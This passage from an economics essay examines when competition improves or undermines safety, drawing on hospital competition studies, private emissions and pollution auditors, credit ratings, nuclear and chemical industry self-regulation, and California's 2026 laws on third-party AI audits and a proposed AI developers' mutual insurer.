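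Living near a hospital does not convincingly explain the gap either, because people lived just as near to their hospitals in 2005, before the gap appeared. A stronger explanation would be something that reached densely populated areas first after 2006. Pollock and colleagues suggested angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery with a small balloon. Bloom and colleagues replied that Cooper's team had controlled for whether each patient had the procedure. When Gaynor's team controlled for how hospitals treated heart attacks, the estimated effect of competition grew.

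Cooper and colleagues also tested whether competition between secondary schools predicted heart attack deaths, and it did not. Schools cluster in cities much as hospitals do, so competition between them should have predicted deaths too if the hospital result were really about cities. A direct comparison of city and non-city areas was less decisive. Its estimate was about half the size of the main one and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which does not rule out some urban effect. Bloom and colleagues were therefore too confident when they wrote that outcomes in urban areas had not improved faster.

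Both sides cited the same survey of patients, in which 49% knew they had a choice and 30% went to a hospital other than their local one. Pollock and colleagues thought the survey counted against the study. Bloom and colleagues thought half of patients knowing was plenty, since a hospital may improve merely because it could lose patients. They are probably right, because losing even a small share of patients can turn a surplus into a deficit.

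The argument became bitter. Bloom and colleagues accused their critics of attacking the research for ideological reasons, to stop a health bill then before Parliament. In 2012 Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener, in *Bad science concerning NHS competition*, accused the economists of data dredging, which means trying one analysis after another until one shows an effect. The charge fits poorly with the published results, which are similar across many ways of measuring competition. The economists' record also does not suggest that they favoured markets regardless of the evidence. Propper had found that competition in the 1990s led to more deaths, and Bloom and colleagues say that some of them helped to get price competition removed from the bill.

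A commentator for the Health Foundation, a British health charity, made a milder criticism that seems fairer. He thought that routine hospital records did not allow a full adjustment for how sick the patients were, and that competition had at best a marginal benefit. The evidence that fixed-price competition reduced heart attack deaths is reasonably good, but the figure of 300 a year is much less certain. The contrast with the 1990s also cannot isolate the effect of fixing prices, because by 2006 more information about quality was public, patients and GPs were choosing hospitals, and NHS spending was rising quickly.

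### When the price does not cover the cost

There is a theory of how fixed-price competition could harm quality, although the economists' side said in a later reply on an LSE blog that critics had offered none. When the fixed price is below the cost of treatment, as with the hip replacement that costs £5,500, a hospital loses money on each extra patient and so has a reason not to attract more by improving quality.

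Moscelli and colleagues found this pattern in England after 2006. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (2024), a review of the research, reports their finding that public hospitals facing more competition provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. The researchers attributed this to fixed prices, which caused hospitals to lose more money on those operations than on heart bypass surgery. They found no effect on bypass surgery. Yet similar studies found that the same reform reduced deaths from heart attacks and broken hips at hospitals with more rivals. Hospitals can apparently become better managed overall and still neglect operations that lose money.

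The evidence on bypass surgery conflicts. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, conclude that the 2006 reform saved bypass patients' lives, partly by changing which hospitals they went to.

American research also shows that competition's effect on quality depends on price. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied Medicare heart attack patients from 1985 to 1994. An excellent hospital may attract most local patients and so look like a monopoly, which would make monopoly appear good for quality. To avoid this problem, they measured competition using estimates of where patients would be expected to go, based on the locations of patients and hospitals.

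The Incidental Economist's *The medical arms race* reports that before 1991, hospital competition raised costs and only sometimes improved health. From 1991, it lowered both costs and deaths. NBER's *Hospital Competition Improves Quality and Lowers Cost* reports that mortality was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the least competitive quarter of markets than in the most competitive areas. Part of the change came from the growth of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that send their members to selected hospitals.

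Gowrisankaran and Town used a similar method in California and found the reverse for Medicare, where more competition meant more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. They attributed this to Medicare paying Californian hospitals too little for heart attack care. Other research found that cuts in Medicare's payments raised mortality, particularly in competitive markets.

*Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* (2022) notes, however, that competition for HMO patients reduced deaths in the Californian study. HMOs bargain with hospitals over price, so competition can improve care even when prices are not fixed. Perhaps large insurers can judge quality better than the NHS's buyers could in the 1990s, and refuse cheap hospitals that provide bad care.

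### Winning by choosing healthier patients

New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on heart bypass surgery, showing how many of each provider's patients died. The aim was to help patients find good surgeons and to make weak ones improve. But surgeons have some say over whom they operate on, whereas every car in a crash test hits the same barrier.

A surgeon might have 100 patients, 90 with a 1% chance of dying and 10 with a 15% chance. On average, 2.4 of them would die. If he turns away the 10 high-risk patients, his expected death rate falls from 2.4% to 1%, although he operates no better than before. Report cards can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but a surgeon who examines patients may notice signs of frailty that the records miss, so he can still improve his score by refusing the frail patients.

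Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, investigated whether this happened. They used national data on Medicare patients who might need heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation, so the results included patients whom surgeons refused. The death rate among bypass patients alone would fall after the report cards appeared even if surgeons had only turned away the sickest.

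Dranove and colleagues found that providers in the two states did select their patients. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. Over a longer period, surgeons and hospitals might have learned to operate better, and the states to adjust the scores more accurately.

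## Private inspectors and auditors: when competitors sell leniency

In many industries, companies choose and pay the inspectors who evaluate them. A factory hires the engineer who measures its chimney smoke, and a company hires the agency that rates its debt. When several inspectors compete for that work, the company can go to whichever one is most likely to give a favorable result.

Competition can then lower safety even though customers are well informed. An inspector provides safety by being strict, and customers can easily see strictness because they find out whether they passed. But they don't want it, so a strict inspector loses sales, and *g* in the break-even condition is negative. A wrong pass mostly harms people other than the customer, such as those who breathe the smoke.

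### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 of these stations carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by offering discounts. Fixed prices led English hospitals to compete on quality, but drivers judge an emissions test mainly by whether their car passes.

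The inspection fee is small, but a garage earns much more from servicing and repairs. Maintaining a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and gross margins on such work were typically 50%, so an owner who took all of it to one garage brought in about $1,100 a year in gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. The station might earn something by repairing a failed car, but the driver could have it retested elsewhere.

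Stations had a simple way to cheat. When a car's computer detects a fault in the emissions system, it turns on a warning light and stores a code. A mechanic can erase both just before the test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough for the computer to repeat its checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars.

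Bennett and colleagues could not watch mechanics erase codes, so they compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

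At 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring stations. These stations have no customers to lose, but their pass rates should still have risen if nearby stations were merely learning tricks from one another. For cars from 2000 or earlier, each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. Rivals made almost no difference for newer cars, on which erasing codes was less useful, and none for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of these results.

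Each nearby rival raised new stations' pass rates at least three times as much as it raised those of established stations, but new stations with no rival nearby were stricter than average. New stations could not offer an introductory discount, and 74% closed within two years.

Competition is only part of the problem, because even a station without rivals nearby wants to keep its repair customers. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail inspection pass by fraud. State enforcement did not remove the temptation to cheat. In 2010 New York's Department of Motor Vehicles carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits of stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

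Other markets may be less vulnerable. *Competition and Misconduct*, a theoretical paper, finds that competition among many small firms need not produce misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional response. Neither condition seems to help much with emissions tests, because pass certificates are interchangeable and the people who breathe the exhaust are not present when the car is tested.

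### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower pays for the rating and saves on interest if it is high, while investors use it for free. The danger here is financial, but the rating agency faces the same conflict as other private inspectors between pleasing the customer and telling everyone else the truth.

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated credit rating, and many policymakers thought that more competition would improve it. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested that belief by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only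 from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport and pipelines. If competition improved ratings, Moody's and S&P should have become more accurate in the industries where Fitch gained the most share.

Becker and Milbourn found the opposite. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

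Companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This suggests that ratings there were not worse simply because defaults were harder to foresee, which would have made competition appear responsible. Becker and Milbourn also estimated Fitch's expected growth in each industry from its 1995 share alone, so later events could not have influenced the estimate.

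Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed that finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share of the same market and the level of ratings. The evidence on credit ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on New York's cars, where the fleet stations and the older models allowed clearer comparisons.

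If Becker and Milbourn are right, the cause may be different from the one in New York. Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, so borrowers were not simply leaving strict agencies for a lenient one. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may explain the decline. Defaults are rare and may be years away, so an agency is accurate today mainly to protect its future profits. A new rival reduces those profits, which makes a good reputation less valuable.

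### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

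Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new two-year system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

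Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Because the regulator now received truthful reports, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the false readings.

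Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for leniency. A plant could no longer rehire a friendly auditor, drop a strict one or threaten to withhold the fee. In the break-even condition, these changes raised *g* from a negative number to zero. But they gave auditors no reason to work hard, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have invented readings without visiting the plant. The rechecks provided a reason because auditors now stood to lose by reporting false readings, which raised *l*.

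Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. The new fee was also higher than plants had usually paid, which may have helped, since auditors cannot measure emissions properly for less than the work costs. But the reform stopped auditors from competing for customers, so it clearly did not succeed by making them compete harder.

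### Private regulators for AI

Some proposals for regulating AI would keep that competition and try to direct it. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. In their scheme, a government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators able to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and less burdensome ways of achieving the outcome.

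Like a New York driver, a developer in this market picks and pays its inspector. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent a race to the bottom by checking results and withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose developers miss the target. That seems workable for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for the government to measure their safety, but it would work less well for rare disasters. A lax regulator might approve reckless systems for years before one did serious harm, just as a credit agency can inflate ratings for years before borrowers default.

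How the government pays or penalises the regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. In its model, developers can behave safely or recklessly, and regulators can put more or less effort into catching the reckless ones.

Bova and colleagues warn that the obvious reward for regulators, a bounty for each violation they find, can be self-defeating. Suppose a thorough inspection costs a regulator 2, the bounty is 10, and a careless inspection finds nothing. A thorough inspection is then profitable only if more than one developer in five is reckless. Once thorough inspections push the share below that, regulators earn more by inspecting carelessly, and developers can become reckless again with little risk of being caught.

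Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed a violation they should have caught. Regulators can then earn a living even if most developers are careful. But to discover the misses, the government needs some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. And if there are few violations to miss, a lazy regulator will usually keep its pay. Gujarat's accuracy payments avoided this problem because they rewarded a correct pass as much as a correct fail.

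### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on private checks of AI. The trade publication CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent third-party evaluation and audits. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert verifiers, and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

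AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work, and their staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not.

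Both laws differ from the Gujarat experiment on the points that mattered most there:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Who receives the report? | The regulator | The regulator | The developer |
| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers, at random | Nobody routinely, though the state may investigate complaints |

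The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying only for a pass. But New York's stations also earned the same fee whether a car passed or failed, and they were lenient because they wanted customers to return. California's developers can still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

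Complaints are also a weak substitute for random rechecks. The people who know that an audit was lenient usually work for the auditor or the developer, and neither firm has a reason to report it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, which may expose some cases. Registered auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could examine it. But neither law requires an auditor to send its findings on a particular system to the state. A designated verifier's annual report covers its methods, its funding and changes to its application, so outsiders will find it hard to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones.

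Developers get only a modest legal benefit from an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and the other side can presumably argue that the auditor was lax. That gives developers some reason to choose an auditor whose work they could defend in court.

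An early version of SB 813 offered far more. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have licensed private regulators for three years at a time, an arrangement close to Clark and Hadfield's. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses a later draft, names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

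That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. It might also have lowered *l*, the harm a developer pays for itself, by making it harder for victims to win in court. A certificate is worth less under the final law, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to be audited at all.

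A proposed higher grade for safer systems also disappeared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version with minimum standards, which tested compliance with the law, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded it. Developers could have competed for the advanced grade if customers had used it much as car buyers use a fifth Euro NCAP star. But only Euro NCAP awards its stars, while several verifiers would have awarded the same advanced grade, so developers would have had an incentive to look for the most generous verifier.

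### Supporters, critics and the obstacles to a stricter design

The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents the voluntary framework as a way for California to lead because the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, told legislators that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that AI needs similar checks, according to the hearing-summary site Citizen Portal. He called the bill a good first step. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies usually pay their financial auditors too, and Bennett and colleagues took the phrase "audit shopping" from research on accounting.

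BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, also supported AB 1405, saying it would set clear criteria for independence and professional conduct. Auditors benefit from a law that gives their trade official standing. But careful auditors also have a legitimate interest in keeping out careless ones, because one worthless audit could make customers doubt the rest.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative argued that nobody yet had objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". The final law partly addresses this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist. SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing standards and to consult working groups that include AI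 safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The Chamber's objection would also apply to a stricter law modelled on Gujarat. An engineer who remeasures a chimney's emissions compares a physical quantity with a legal limit. But two competent teams could examine the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is, so a mismatch would not prove that the first team had been lenient. The second team would also need the same access to the developer's systems and secrets. If rechecks were frequent, auditors might use only the tests that are easiest to repeat, even if those miss the worst risks.

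Central payment does not require agreed measurements. California could charge developers a levy, use it to pay verifiers, and assign each developer a verifier at random from those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. If few verifiers qualified, there would sometimes be little choice, but a developer still could not dismiss a strict one. The state would have to make audits compulsory, because developers could otherwise avoid both the levy and random assignment by not being audited. It would also need staff to run the system. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of the register alone, which did not include repeating any audits.

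## Nuclear and chemical plants: when one firm's accident hurts all

American nuclear operators set up a strict inspectorate for themselves, although companies that hire their own inspectors tend to prefer lenient ones. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power in general, including plants that had run for years without trouble. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

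They also had a direct financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, every operator must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. The nuclear blogger Devanney writes that operators realized only after Three Mile Island that this made them each other's insurers. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth history of how the industry changed after the accident, describes the same predicament.

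### How nuclear operators police each other

INPO's inspection teams include experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, who know where a plant's problems are likely to be. Each plant receives a score, which INPO keeps from the public but has shown to the industry's chief executives at their meetings. The head of a badly run plant therefore faces peers who know how bad it is and whose companies would help pay for an accident there.

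Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that inspections also affect the premiums of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own. Trout also reports that INPO's pressure contributed to an executive's removal. According to Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The threat of losing insurance probably matters more than the premiums. The separate policies that cover harm to the public at one time cost an average of about $800,000 a year per reactor, and a plant's safety record could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The gap between the best and worst plants was thus about $400,000 a year, which is little money for the owner of a reactor.

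The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has the strongest sanction because it can close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO has twice given the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO could be polite to a poor performer because both knew the NRC might step in next.

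### Whether INPO made plants safer

Rees judged INPO a surprising success, and the industry's record did improve. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) found in *Learning by Accident?* that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident.

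It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Government scrutiny seems to have mattered too. Reactors that spent 10% longer under review for an operating licence later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences between them.

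Some critics thought the NRC was far too weak to deserve such credit. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the official was right, INPO deserves more of the credit for the improvement.

Peer inspection has also had failures. In 1996 all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were on the NRC's list of plants needing extra attention, and TIME ran a cover story about managers there who harassed employees for raising safety concerns. The NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from the plant. INPO may have known of the problems and pressed the owner to fix them, but outsiders could not tell because INPO's findings are confidential. Confidentiality makes operators more willing to be frank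 with inspectors, but it also hides the inspectors' mistakes.

### Owners who lose money in every outage

INPO's early members hardly competed. Most were utilities with local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices to cover their costs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

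Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed over the same years at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not. She counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. She also examined workers' radiation exposure.

All of these measures improved at the reactors that changed hands, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman cites research by Davis and Wolfram, who found that the same sales raised the plants' output by 10 percentage points, so the safety gains did not come from running the plants less.

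Her explanation is that outages became more expensive for the owner. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power for $40 per megawatt-hour and saves only $10 per megawatt-hour when it stops. Each day of outage costs the owner $720,000, and a month over $21 million, before any repairs. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, but the new owners could not, so they had more reason to maintain the equipment well.

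In the break-even condition, the sales raised *l*, the harm that a firm bears itself. They did not change *g*, because households don't choose their electricity by the reactor's safety record. If Hausman is right, competition improved safety here without a race to the top, because owners gained from keeping their own plants running and did not need to be safer than anyone else.

The improvement is less certain than it first appeared. Other researchers later corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found much smaller effects on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The sales do not seem to have made routine safety worse, which is notable given the fears at the time, but the evidence that they improved it is weak.

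### Rare catastrophes

The fear of outages protects the public only from dangers that also interrupt production. An owner will replace a worn pump because it may stop the reactor next month, but has less reason to build a higher flood wall, which earns nothing in a year without a flood. Avoiding outages can also conflict with safety. If an engineer hears an odd vibration and wants to shut the reactor down to find the cause, the owner would lose $720,000 for each day of the shutdown.

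In a hypothetical example, a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $200 billion of damage, and its owner can lose at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the owner's expected loss is only $500,000. A safety system that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year but save the owner only $250,000, so the owner would not buy it.

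Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly, so Hausman's study assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have one. She regards strict regulation as necessary because the law limits what owners must pay after a disaster. Her explanation also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since an unsafe plant loses revenue partly because the regulator can close it. Owners about to shut a plant for good may skip repairs because they have little future revenue to protect.

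### Responsible Care: a standard without penalties

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

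The programme recommended over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and members chose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

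King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then judged each plant against others of similar size in the same industry.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as one would expect of firms with more reputation to lose, and so were dirtier ones. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox advise caution about this difference because it was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. But none of their analyses showed that the programme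 had helped.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion with data up to 2001. Firms may join such a programme because they pollute heavily, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the pollution it caused. They therefore predicted membership from other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that the programme caused members' plants to pollute 15.9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

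The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership reduced them by 69%. A different method gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants instead of 2.99. One plausible reason for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly drift over other people. Companies therefore had reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checked, while following advice on cutting emissions often cost them money and benefited their neighbours.

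Responsible Care may also have done more for the industry's image than for its neighbours. King and Lenox suggest that it worked as a smoke screen, because outsiders found it harder to identify the polluters once every member displayed the same commitment. Later evidence suggests that the programme reduced the damage that members' troubles did to the rest of the industry. That lowers *r*, the loss from shared reputation, even if safety does not improve.

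### Certification from outside

As a remedy, the association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

The published version of the research, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it probably would have detected a large one.

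The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a company with unambitious goals could still pass. By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so much of what the auditors certified was already compulsory.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme caused the reduction. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but from 1990 Responsible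 Care's members improved more slowly than non-members.

### Why everyone wants the standard and nobody wants to pay

In both the nuclear and chemical industries, companies suffered from a shared reputation, which led each industry to write a common standard. Jennifer Nash, who studied American trade associations, found that they impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. But a firm can want a standard to exist without wanting to follow it. In the two-firm game, *r* cancelled out of each firm's decision, and the problem gets worse with more firms.

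Suppose 50 companies could each take a precaution that costs 10. It reduces the company's own expected losses by 4 and those of each of the other 49 companies by 1, because they too would suffer from its accident. If all 50 take the precaution, each pays 10 and saves 53, so every company should vote for a standard that requires it. Yet whatever the others do, any company is better off by 6 if it quietly skips the precaution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies such free riding as a basic difficulty for industries that regulate themselves.

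A penalty can make cheating unprofitable, but only if inspectors have some chance of catching it. If they are certain to catch it, any penalty above 6 is enough. If they catch it half the time, the penalty must be above 12. Inspection without a penalty does little more than embarrass the company.

INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run reactor looked like, and a poor score could lead to humiliation before other chief executives, higher insurance premiums or a visit from the NRC. Responsible Care began without inspectors or credible penalties. The auditors it added in 2005 looked at management systems instead of emissions, and members still had little reason to fear expulsion.

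The comparison favors INPO a little, because it had other advantages. King and Lenox list several, including a smaller number of companies and limits on competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly could tell another utility how to prevent a valve from sticking without losing customers. Chemical companies also had far less to fear from each other's accidents. If a reactor anywhere in the country melted down, every operator would receive a bill under the Price-Anderson Act, whereas Bhopal damaged public trust in Union Carbide's rivals, a loss that is harder to measure and easier to repair with advertising.

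### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout proposes an arrangement like the nuclear one for frontier AI developers, who would jointly own a mutual insurer covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary insurers usually exclude. He expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so developers already have a common interest in preventing one. A mutual would give them a way to act on that interest, because one member's disaster would drain their shared fund, and the others would therefore have a reason to inspect that member and charge it more if it is careless. In the break-even condition, the mutual turns some of *r* into *l*, because part of the loss that a careless developer would inflict on its rivals comes back to it as a higher premium.

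The idea has support beyond Trout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a dedicated mutual as one possible way to cover the largest risks, alongside catastrophe bonds and government backing. The report's many contributors include staff of insurers, universities and AI companies, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his 2025 article.

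Trout does not expect developers to form a mutual on their own. He wants a law that requires them to insure against catastrophes and forbids them from using a pure captive, an insurer that one company owns and that covers only that company. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argued that developers should be liable for catastrophic accidents even when they were not at fault, up to a limit. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but damage above it would still be missing from *l*, as it is for nuclear plants.

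Setting the premiums would be difficult. Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Trout and colleagues add that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so insurers may learn little about this year's model from last year's record. They suggest basing prices on tests of current systems, much as cyber insurers hire people to attack a client's network. That would require an AI equivalent of an INPO inspection, but experts do not yet agree on what a safe frontier model looks like.

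Rivalry is a bigger obstacle for AI developers than it was for the utilities. An inspector on loan from another developer could learn trade secrets worth billions, and members might vote for safety rules that would slow down whichever of them was ahead. Outside inspectors would reduce both dangers. But with so few frontier developers, a mutual could not spread its losses widely, and it could be crippled if one large member withdrew.

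Premiums alone may also be too small to change a developer's decisions. Perrigo estimated that holding back the first Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and a developer facing that choice would hardly notice a surcharge of a few million. Refusing to insure the developer would be a far stronger threat, but only if the law required developers to have insurance to operate.

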